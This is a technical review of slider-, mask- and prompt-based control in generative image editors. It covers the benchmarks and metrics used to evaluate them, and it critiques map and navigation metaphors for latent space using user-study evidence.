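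Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) note in *UniSlider* that early text-driven editors of these kinds could be very precise. But each edit required a new inversion and often a search specific to that image, and the user had to describe the finished picture instead of the change.

Newer editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit do not need inversion. An autoencoder compresses the photograph, and the network receives the compressed version at every step, along with the noisy image and a written instruction. These editors learn from examples that each contain a photograph, an instruction and the edited result.

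A face-editing test in *SliderEdit* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much avoiding inversion helps. Concept Sliders, an older method that requires inversion for real photographs, changed identity by 0.71, as measured by a face-recognition network. FLUX.1 Kontext changed it by 0.27 when the researchers only varied its built-in setting for prompt strength. The two methods also use different base models, so inversion may not explain the whole gap.

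### Ways to build a slider

An instruction normally produces one result, with no setting for how much to change. One way to add a slider is to train a small change to the editor's weights and scale it:

W(α) = W₀ + αBA.

W₀ is an original weight matrix, and B and A are narrow matrices whose product has low rank. A rank-16 change to a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix requires training 96,000 numbers instead of nine million. Concept Sliders trains a separate change for each attribute from a small set of contrasting images.

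SliderEdit trains one change that works for many instructions. Its training objective is to cancel an instruction:

L = ‖v_adapted(Z, X, P) − v(Z, X, P without Pᵢ)‖².

Here v is the velocity that the editor computes from the noisy image Z, the photograph X and the prompt P. At α = 0, the editor is unchanged and makes the full edit. At α = 1, the adapted editor should behave as if the instruction Pᵢ were missing. Negative values exaggerate the edit. Applying the weight change only to the tokens of one instruction gives each instruction in a prompt its own slider. Zarei and colleagues needed only 1,000 to 8,000 training examples.

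Another approach gives the network the desired edit strength as an extra input. Training requires examples of partly finished edits, which ordinary datasets lack. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) creates them by editing each photograph at full strength and using a morphing method to fill in the stages in between. A filter then removes sequences that are uneven or that begin with a poor inversion. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues point out that the slider inherits any flaws in the morphing.

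A user can also use text interpolation, which requires no training. It replaces each word vector y in the instruction with (1 − β)y + βy₀, where y₀ is the vector of an empty filler token. In the SliderEdit experiments, setting β = 1 removed the edit completely, but intermediate values gave only limited and discontinuous control.

Other methods work on the velocities. The simplest blends the velocity for the edit with the velocity for a neutral instruction:

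v = (1 − α)v_edit + αv_neutral.

The blend changes evenly with α at any one step, but each step also changes the image from which the network computes the next velocities, so the finished pictures may still change unevenly. *FlowSlider* (2026) describes directly scaling the whole edit as "typically unstable" and instead splits the velocity into parts before scaling it.

A smooth slider that required training is not evidence that the original model had a matching axis, because the training may have created the smoothness. A slider that works without training is better evidence. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues trained weight changes on 1 to 32 edits at a time. The sliders became almost perfectly even with few edits and less even with more, though higher-rank weight changes could accommodate more edits before the evenness declined. The evenness therefore depended on how much the added weights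 could fit.

### How SlideBench measures a slider

*SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues) introduced a benchmark called SlideBench in October 2026. It has seven categories, such as lighting, camera and character, divided into 57 subcategories with five examples each. In one example, the task is to change a village street from evening sunlight to midnight. The researchers render each slider at eight evenly spaced positions.

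To measure steady progress, two language models that can interpret images, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compare each picture with the next and choose the one with the stronger edit. The score is

MP = (1 / (|J|(T − 1))) Σ_J Σ_t m_t,

where J is the set of judges and T the number of pictures. The value m_t is 1 if the judge chooses the later picture and 0 otherwise, including for ties. Guessing would give about 0.5.

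To measure continuity, the researchers compute the distance d_t between each pair of neighbouring pictures and the standard deviation of these distances:

U = exp(−std(d₁, …, d_{T−1})).

U equals 1 when a slider's steps are equal, but also when the slider changes nothing. U is therefore multiplied by e, a judge's rating from 0 to 1 of how strongly the last picture shows the edit. The final score is the average of this product over LPIPS and the features of three image networks.

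To measure independence, they move slider k through A positions while the other sliders stay fixed. They record how well each picture matches a caption for another attribute j:

D = (1/A) Σ |s_j(I_a) − s̄_j|.

Here s_j(I_a) is the match at position a and s̄_j is the average match. If moving a smile slider raises the match for "curly hair" from 0.20 to 0.24 and then to 0.28, D is 0.027. A lower D is better, but D covers only attributes that have their own sliders. Zarei and colleagues caution that D is not fully reliable because the networks that compute the match are not sensitive enough to small changes.

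| Method | Steady progress | Continuity × edit strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextSteer (text interpolation) | 0.505 | 0.635 | 0.569 |
| SDEdit (partial noising) | 0.559 | 0.660 | 0.609 |
| SliderEdit | 0.622 | 0.679 | 0.651 |
| Blend of two predictions | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.654 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | 0.703 | 0.652 | 0.677 |
| VeloEdit (velocity adjustment) | 0.697 | 0.673 | 0.685 |
| SliderEdit++ | 0.785 | 0.839 | 0.812 |

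Text interpolation made steady progress no more often than chance. VeloEdit, which also needs no training, did slightly better overall than both older trained sliders. The original editors therefore seem to have some usable ordering, though how much depends on where one interpolates. In sample pictures from the older methods, hair stayed nearly the same over part of the range and then suddenly changed colour. With several sliders, moving one could also change the attribute another controlled.

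The continuity column is a weak measure of such jumps. If a slider makes its entire change in one step of 0.7 and changes nothing in the other six, U is still 0.78. Every older method in the table scored below 0.68 after multiplication by edit strength. If the distances are on a similar scale, much of the older methods' shortfall comes from weak final edits rather than jumps. SDEdit's scores fit this explanation, since they range only from 0.653 to 0.663 across the four distance measures.

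### Training the middle of the slider

The jumps occur because nothing constrains the slider positions between α = 0 and α = 1, and scaling weights evenly does not scale their effect evenly. SliderEdit's training sets a target only at α = 1, and the original editor determines the result at α = 0. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of ten layers passes on a share 1 − α of the edit. The share left after all ten is (1 − α)¹⁰, which is 35% at α = 0.1 and 11% at α = 0.2, so most of the visible change would happen in the first fifth of the slider.

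Longer training made the problem worse, because the weight changes grew and the slider began to act like a switch. SliderEdit relied on stopping the training early, which also limited the strength of its effect. SliderEdit++ instead adds penalties. It picks two random positions α₁ and α₂, finds their midpoint α_m, and penalises

L_vel = ‖v(α_m) − ½(v(α₁) + v(α₂))‖².

If this is zero for all pairs, the velocity changes linearly with α. Uniform changes in velocity may still look uneven, so another penalty applies the same rule to the image features of the predicted clean picture. A further penalty limits how much each layer's weight change can stretch any vector.

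For prompts with several instructions, SliderEdit++ also compares the velocity changes δ_a and δ_b caused by suppressing two different instructions. It penalises the absolute cosine of the angle between them,

L_dis = |⟨δ_a, δ_b⟩| / (‖δ_a‖ ‖δ_b‖),

which is zero when they are at right angles. As with projected directions in GANs, right angles between the changes reduce interference but do not guarantee that the visible attributes stay separate.

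SliderEdit++'s overall score of 0.812 is 18.5% higher than VeloEdit's 0.685. Part of this gain comes from a newer base editor, FLUX Klein 4B. The researchers retrained the original SliderEdit on the same editor and it scored 0.721, so the penalties account for a 12.6% improvement. Each penalty alone raised the score to between 0.769 and 0.785. These single-slider scores do not measure leakage. With several sliders, the overall score, which includes independence, rose from 0.710 to 0.881. People also preferred the new sliders.

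Serrano-Lozano and colleagues, who also worked at Adobe Research, reached a similar diagnosis independently of SlideBench. They describe three faults in existing sliders: stretches where nothing happens, sudden jumps, and reversals, where the edit partly disappears as the slider advances. Their condition for a good slider is

D(x, x_s) = s · D(x, x₁),

where x is the photograph, x_s the picture at strength s, x₁ the full edit and D a measure of visible difference. They train a weight change to satisfy this condition and to stay on a direct path to the full edit. When they trained only the unedited end, progress was about three times less steady and less even, which supports the explanation that the untrained middle causes the faults.

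UniSlider also adjusts the scale for each edit, by rendering a few pictures and spacing the slider positions according to how much the picture visibly changes. This cannot fix every slider. Applied to SliderEdit, it made the steps more even but increased a measure of reversals by 34%, because it placed more positions where the edit reversed direction. In a study with 25 people and 881 pairs of sliders, participants judged UniSlider more even in about 83% of its comparisons. It has not been compared with SliderEdit++.

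### What written instructions leave unchanged

Current instruction-based editors can make complicated changes, but they often alter things the user did not mention. In *From Evaluation to Evolution*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 editor configurations using a checklist for each request of what should change and what should stay. A language model scored each result from 0 to 5. For single photographs, the average preservation score was 4.08 for Seedream-5.0-Pro, 4.05 for GPT-Image-2, 3.75 for Nano-Banana-Pro and 3.47 for Qwen-Image-3.0.

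A version of HunyuanImage 3.0 had the best preservation score, 4.18, partly because it sometimes changed less. On edits of actions and interactions, it scored only 3.64 for making the requested change, compared with 4.38 for GPT-Image-2. Even among GPT-Image-2 results with an overall score of at least 4, 49% failed badly on at least one checklist item.

Measurements outside a mask can rank editors differently. *MaskFlow* (Xu, Yong and colleagues, 2026) used SSIM to compare the area outside the intended edit with the original photograph. SSIM measures local similarity in brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical pictures. The table combines the *MaskFlow* results for general scenes with the checklist scores of He and colleagues for the editors in both studies.

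| Editor | Requested change (0–5) | Preservation (0–5) | SSIM outside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 4.30 | 4.05 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 3.96 | 3.57 | 0.74 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 2.06 | 3.34 | 0.79 |
| HiDream-O1-Image | 3.16 | 2.94 | 0.49 |

The first three editors' order by SSIM is the reverse of their order by preservation score. The studies used different photographs and requests, but the two measures also respond to different changes. If an editor redraws the whole picture and shifts it by a few pixels, SSIM falls sharply even if a viewer notices nothing. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) therefore reports both SSIM and a language model's judgement. Two of its settings differed in SSIM on all three models tested, but only one setting significantly lowered the judge's preservation score. *GEditBench v2* (2026) also argues that standard measures do not adequately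 capture whether identity and structure are preserved.

Training an editor to follow instructions better can make it worse at preserving the rest of the image. In *CoCoEdit*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured preservation by the PSNR outside the edited area, where higher values mean less pixel error. On FLUX.1 Kontext, a training method called Edit-R1 raised the editing score from 6.29 to 7.11 out of 10 but lowered PSNR from 24.2 to 19.0 decibels, which means typical pixel error rose from about 6% to 11% of the brightness range.

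CoCoEdit rewards similarity outside a mask during training, but the user does not need to supply a mask afterwards. It raised the editing score to 6.94 and PSNR to 25.3. The trade-off between similarity and editing quality is not fixed, and it matters how training weights them. When the researchers weighted the two equally, the model eventually stopped making any edits.

Small unwanted changes can accumulate when a user makes several edits in a row. *ACEdit* (2026) tested 252 sequences of ten successive edits and had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the editor avoided unrequested changes. The base editor averaged 3.03, and the version trained for repeated editing averaged 3.85.

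### When to use a mask, a slider or a sentence

None of these studies compares masks, sliders and written instructions on the same edits at the same strength, but their results suggest when each is likely to cause the least leakage.

A mask is best when the change has a clear outline, especially if the picture contains several similar objects. MaskFlow adds less noise outside the mask than inside it, so the network can use the surroundings as context while generating the edit. It also smooths the boundary at every step. On Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, MaskFlow raised SSIM outside the mask from 0.74 to 0.9999. The benchmark's instructions don't include the object's location, so an editor without a mask may have changed the wrong object. More specific instructions could have narrowed the gap.

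A mask can also be too restrictive. If someone masks a lamp and asks to turn it on, the light should also fall on the wall outside the mask. A written instruction allows this change, and is also better suited to turning day into night or replacing a car along with its reflection.

A mask around a face cannot separate a smile from age, because both affect the same pixels. A slider may help by letting the user stop before the person starts to look different, but the evidence that sliders separate such attributes better is modest. In the face test, SliderEdit changed identity by 0.26 to 0.27, compared with 0.27 for the editor's built-in strength setting, and the researchers did not match the methods by the size of the intended change. A slider can't correct a full edit that is wrong, because it only moves the image gradually towards that result.

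Both SliderEdit++ and UniSlider can combine a slider with a mask. If M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and z₀ is the compressed photograph, they replace the noisy image z with

M · z + (1 − M) · ((1 − σ)z₀ + σε),

where σ is the noise level and ε is random noise. This restores the original surroundings while the slider controls the change inside. UniSlider also accepts values of M between 0 and 1 for a gradual boundary. In one example, a slider changes only a blue car while another changes the style of the whole scene. The results are sample pictures, so it is not yet known how much the mask reduces a slider's leakage on average.

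## Where the language of maps and navigation misleads

People often describe latent space as a territory in which users visit regions and travel along directions. This suggests that it works like a road map, with fixed positions, meaningful distances, routes that can be retraced and one legend for the whole map.

Positions in a GAN's latent space are fixed once training ends, but retraining can change the axes. CTPwiki's *Latent space*, an encyclopedia-style entry on AI image-making, recommends thinking of the space as a map but adds that retraining partly redraws the map. The entry also notes that one picture may involve several models, including one that encodes the prompt and another that enlarges the result, each with its own latent space.

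Distances are less dependable. Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, points out that in a space of n dimensions nearly every standard Gaussian vector has a length close to √n, and that nearly every pair of such vectors is almost at right angles. The law of cosines then gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2‖x‖‖y‖ cos θ ≈ 2n.

StyleGAN2's random vectors have 512 numbers each. Two of them are typically 32 apart, and about 95% of pairs are between 30 and 34 apart, so a user can learn little from the distance between two randomly drawn faces. Distances can be more informative where training has arranged the vectors. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* cites a 2024 comparison in which StyleGAN placed colours that people find similar close together, while diffusion models did not.

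A user can return to an earlier picture in a GAN by subtracting the vector they added. With a text prompt, they can do this only if they also kept the random seed, because the same prompt gives different pictures from different starting noise.

The label given to a direction is most reliable when all the examples are alike, as with aligned portraits. Even among portraits, though, the wrinkle direction that Härkönen and colleagues found had no significant effect on children's faces. In language models, Tan and colleagues found that for some behaviours, a single vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions.

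### How UMAP draws a latent space

Designers who want a visual map often use UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in 2018 to draw high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. It first links each sample to its nearest neighbours, often 15, and gives each link a weight that falls with distance. It then moves the samples on the map, pulling linked ones together and pushing others apart, until the layout fits the weights as well as it can.

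A UMAP plot mainly preserves which samples are neighbours. UMAP adjusts the weights between neighbours to the spacing around each sample, so a tight group and a loose one can come out the same size. A gap twice as wide on the page does not necessarily represent twice the original distance. Li and colleagues compared UMAP with other methods while developing LatentGandr, their tool for exploring StyleGAN2, and report that UMAP keeps local connections but often distorts distances.

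A flat map of a high-dimensional latent space generally distorts distances. At most three points on a page can all be equally far apart. With four points at the corners of a square, for example, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides. In 512 dimensions, as many as 513 points can be equally far apart, and random latent vectors come close to this arrangement. Any flat drawing of them must place some pairs close together and others far apart, even though the original distances hardly differ. A cluster or gap on the page is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to check the original vectors and decode some pictures.

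### PolyGandr, a map that users can steer with

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PolyGandr*, combine a UMAP map with the latent arithmetic of earlier sections. They drew 20,000 latent vectors from StyleGAN2 models of faces and cats, recorded the activations of an early block of the generator, and used UMAP to place each sample on the map. An edit then takes four steps:

1. The user places a circular lens on the map to choose a start point. The system averages the latent vectors of the samples under the lens, giving more weight to those near its centre. With one weighting rule, samples at distances 1, 2 and 4 count for 57%, 29% and 14%.
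2. The user places two more lenses on contrasting examples, such as older and younger faces. Subtracting one average from the other gives the direction.
3. A slider sets the step size α, and the system adds α times this direction to the start point.
4. The system decodes a series of pictures along the path and uses UMAP to draw the path on the map.

CTPwiki's *Maps* repeats Alfred Korzybski's warning that a map is not the territory. Here, the map shows activations with 32,768 values each, while the edit changes w, a vector of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues mapped the activations because the vectors used for editing looked too uniform when projected. A straight path through W can therefore look bent on the map. The bend may come from the generator's layers or from UMAP, so it isn't evidence that W is curved.

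The lens has a related problem because it averages samples that are neighbours on the map but whose w vectors may not be close together. The picture decoded from the average may belong elsewhere on the map, a mismatch that Li and colleagues leave to future work. With a fixed layout, moving the lens reaches only a two-dimensional surface within the 512-dimensional space. Users can reach other points by rearranging the samples in a second, local view, but each result is still an average of the samples on display.

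In one demonstration, the researchers made an age direction and applied it to a man's face and a woman's. Both faces aged, but near the end of the range the woman began to look like a man. They then changed the mix of younger faces that defined the direction until the edited face stayed female. This is a practical fix for someone editing that picture. But they adjusted the direction while looking at the result, so the fix doesn't show that the new direction separates age from gender in other faces, and they report no measure of leakage.

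Li and colleagues' main simplification is to apply one direction to every starting point, which treats the latent space as flat. They acknowledge that this is an approximation whose validity is local and depends on the model. It lets users get results in near real time with StyleGAN2.

They also mapped 4,000 chairs generated by Stable Diffusion XL, and the chairs formed approximate groups by style. Their prompts had named six styles, so the groups show that the finished latent grids preserve a difference the researchers had asked for, but not that the model itself divides chairs into six kinds. Averaging two grids tended to give a blurred picture, so the system adds noise to the average and denoises it again. The picture the user sees therefore depends on this second round of generation as well as on the chosen location.

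The user study involved one expert, an engineer who designs kirigami structures, which are cut from flat sheets and unfold into three dimensions. In a 40-minute session, the engineer explored a map of 20,000 four-sided shapes, and a geometric program turned each chosen shape into a cutting pattern. The map made it easy to try very different shapes, but the engineer preferred to refine them by moving the corners directly. When a shape could not be built, the interface gave little help in finding one that could. The study supports using a map to browse designs, but it did not test whether people can control a learned generative model this way, because the geometric program was not a learned model.

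### What people achieve with sliders and maps

Larger studies have measured how well people control StyleGAN2. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to recreate faces. For each task, they shifted a random face by random amounts along the first 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 or 10 GANSpace components. Each component had its own slider, so a perfect match was always possible. Every participant used both plain sliders and sliders that showed five preview pictures.

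Each additional slider increased the number of adjustments by about 19% and the time taken by about 23 seconds. Participants also ended up further from the target, measured both by slider positions and by a face-recognition network. They found tasks with more sliders more demanding and frustrating, and rated their own performance lower. The number of sliders always increased during a session, so practice should have made the later tasks, which had more sliders, easier, although tiredness may have made them harder. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once, and expect sliders with clearer meanings to take less effort to use. The sliders in their study had no labels, and 35% of the 78 people who suggested improvements asked for them.

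How much control people feel they have can differ from how much they measurably have, and the previews are an example. People made fewer adjustments with them and were less likely to overshoot the target, but the previews had no significant effect on time, final accuracy or reported workload. Yet of the 51 people who commented on how easy the sliders were to interpret, 37% said they preferred the previews and 8% the plain sliders.

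Li and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested LatentGandr against the preview sliders. LatentGandr divides the latent space into neighbourhoods, shows them as a map of thumbnails, and computes separate principal components for each. Fifteen students recreated six pictures of wild animals with each tool, using eight dimensions in both. Accuracy was about the same. Participants needed more actions and time with LatentGandr, but reported more confidence in finding their way around. Some suggested using the map to choose a starting picture and sliders to refine it.

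The researchers conclude that LatentGandr "outperforms" methods like GANSlider. Their tests of the components support this, since six local components described the samples better than eight global ones. The recreation task does not support it, because accuracy was measured as a distance in latent space, and in one example the picture with the larger distance looked more like the target. Asking people to judge the likeness would avoid relying on these distances.

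Users can also search for their own directions. In *GANzilla* (2022), 12 participants looked through groups of random edits, selected promising ones and combined them. When they tried to reproduce edits from before-and-after pictures, 33 of the 36 results ranked among the five closest matches when compared with 1,000 random directions. The results were not exact copies, however. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, average similarity to the target was between 0.42 and 0.54 for the three tasks, compared with 0.25 to 0.39 for the unedited faces. Participants rated their overall success at 5.5 out of 7. They could also highlight an area to edit, but some noticed that the edit largely missed that area or changed other parts of the face.

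*GANravel* (2023) gives users ways to reduce such leakage. Sixteen participants chose and weighted example faces, and could paint over areas that a direction should affect more or less. The researchers used a classifier for 40 attributes to compare the resulting directions for glasses, smiling and age with those from four other methods. The participants' directions added the intended attribute in 75% of cases, compared with 67% to 72% for the other methods, but the difference was not significant. However, with their directions only 3.4% of the 40 attributes disappeared and 4.6% appeared, compared with 6.3% and 8.8% for InterFaceGAN, the best of the other methods. People can therefore improve a direction by hand, although these participants all had at least five years of programming experience.

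Having more ways to act may itself make users feel in control. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), eight people used a tool for making text, images and video and rated their sense of agency in a questionnaire. They most often defined agency as control over the process. A map or preview can give users that control without bringing the result closer to what they wanted, which would explain the confidence of LatentGandr's users.

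### How much of the space prompts can reach

Most users of image generators write prompts and never see a latent vector. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate two reasons why a user may not get the picture they want. If r measures how well a picture serves the user's goal, then

r_best − r_user = (r_best − r_model) + (r_model − r_user).

Here r_best is the score of the best conceivable picture, r_model is the score of the best picture the model can produce, and r_user is the score of the picture the user gets. If these are 10, 9 and 6, the user loses 1 point to the model's limits and 3 points to the difficulty of steering it.

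To isolate the second part, the researchers generated a target picture with a model and asked people to reproduce it by prompting the same model. They collected 2,770 attempts from 277 people using ten models, with five attempts per target. Other people judged 60% of the results unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the improvement came from trying several times. A language model that rewrote the first prompt without seeing the target or any result achieved 52% of the improvement that people did, judged by the best attempt. The image models tested, such as DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, are now old, so the failure rate may be lower today.

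In a second experiment with 500 people and Stable Diffusion 1.4, some participants kept writing prompts. Others chose between their current picture and two variations, which the system made by shifting its noise and prompt vectors. In one version, the system had also learned how large to make the shifts at each stage. The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the target than the first.

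| Method | Varied images | Geometric tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Choosing variations | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Choosing variations, learned step sizes | 74.2% | 70.7% |

People who chose variations could always keep their current picture, so a bad suggestion did little harm, whereas the last of several prompts could easily be worse than the first. The result is still useful because those choosing variations only had to recognise which picture was closer to their goal, without a map, a named direction or a description of what was missing.

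De Filippi, an artist and legal scholar, argues that prompts confine users to a small "promptable" part of the latent space. In this account, training on human preferences narrows the outputs to a familiar style, and a prompt can never reach anything that nobody has named. Artists who worked with GANs before prompts existed had to search the space directly. De Filippi recommends returning to direct search by sampling latent vectors without text, adding attribute directions or starting from a reference image.

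The argument about preference training is plausible, but the one about names is too strong. A prompt can combine familiar words into an unfamiliar scene, and the random seed supplies many details that the prompt does not mention. Some pictures may still be unlikely under any prompt, and direct sampling is a reasonable way to look for them, although De Filippi reports that most results are ugly or dull. The experiments of Vafa and colleagues do not test whether such pictures exist, because the targets that people failed to reach had all been generated from written prompts.

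De Filippi also imagines the space as a set of rings, with familiar forms at the centre and noise at the edge. The rings describe how familiar the pictures look, but they don't match the positions of random vectors. In 512 dimensions, nearly all of them lie between 21 and 24 units from the centre, so ordinary pictures come from a thin shell.

### Archives, libraries and navigation as knowledge

Other writers use the metaphor to explain what a model has learned. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* treats latent space as an archive of culture that orders images by visual similarity and reflects the biases of its training data and design. Unlike an ordinary archive, it has places for pictures that nobody has made. The essay argues that a user can search it by a property, such as the country where a photograph was taken, only if the model has learned that property. A successful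 search is good evidence that the model has learned the property, but a failed search may only mean that the search method was too simple.

In *The Aleph & Other Metaphors for Image Generation*, Ramos, Dibia and colleagues (2022) prefer to compare latent space to an infinite library, with the encoder that interprets the prompt as its librarian. They value the comparison because libraries suggest features that designers could build, such as an index or themed halls, while talk of a model "dreaming" suggests nothing a user could do. They acknowledge that latent space has no index people can understand, and call prompt-writing an indirect way to navigate it.

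In *Between the Discrete and the Infinite*, Schaerf, Zapata Guzmán and colleagues (2025) contrast Jorge Luis Borges's library, which contains every combination of a fixed set of letters, with Italo Calvino's atlas, which shows cities that do not yet have a form or a name. They think the atlas better suits a continuous latent space. They also warn that common metaphors for AI can oversimplify and hide how the systems work. These comparisons help people think about what a model might contain, but they don't help predict what a particular edit will change.

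Levin makes a stronger claim, that generative models know things by navigating. In Levin's account, a model produces an output by moving along a learned surface that contains far more points than the training examples, so it can produce something new and coherent without reasoning with symbols or recombining stored pieces. Levin calls this navigational knowledge and considers it a third way of producing knowledge.

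A continuous generator can produce outputs that were not in its training data. Whether they are coherent depends on the model and the location in the latent space. Outputs near borders, for example, can be poor. The word "navigation" fits diffusion models, which work in many steps, better than GANs, which follow no route between pictures.

Levin also argues that in high dimensions meaning depends on direction rather than distance, because distances become nearly equal while angles remain informative. But if all vectors have the same length r, the squared distance between two of them is 2r²(1 − cos θ), so ranking neighbours by distance or by angle gives the same order. The results Levin relies on also concern random vectors, and Levin acknowledges that trained ones do not meet the assumptions exactly. Experiments that change a model's geometry, such as those on the curves for weekdays and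 line lengths, give stronger evidence that the model uses it. They cover particular concepts in particular layers, and don't establish a general way of knowing.

### Plainer wordings

Map language is convenient shorthand among people who know what a researcher tested. When stating evidence, it is safer to name the change, the outputs it affected and the range over which it worked.

| Map language | Plainer wording |
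|---|---|
| This is the smile direction. | Adding this vector raised smiling in these faces over this range. |
| Orange cats live in this corner. | Many of the samples that UMAP drew in this corner show orange cats. |
| These two styles are far apart. | UMAP drew these two groups apart, and we have not compared their original distances. |
| My prompt took me to the wrong region. | This prompt and seed gave a picture unlike the one I wanted. |
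| Ten sliders let users go anywhere. | Ten sliders change the face in ten ways, and people matched targets less accurately as sliders were added. |
| The model travels from Monday to Thursday. | Replacing one layer's activation with points along this curve made Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday more likely. |
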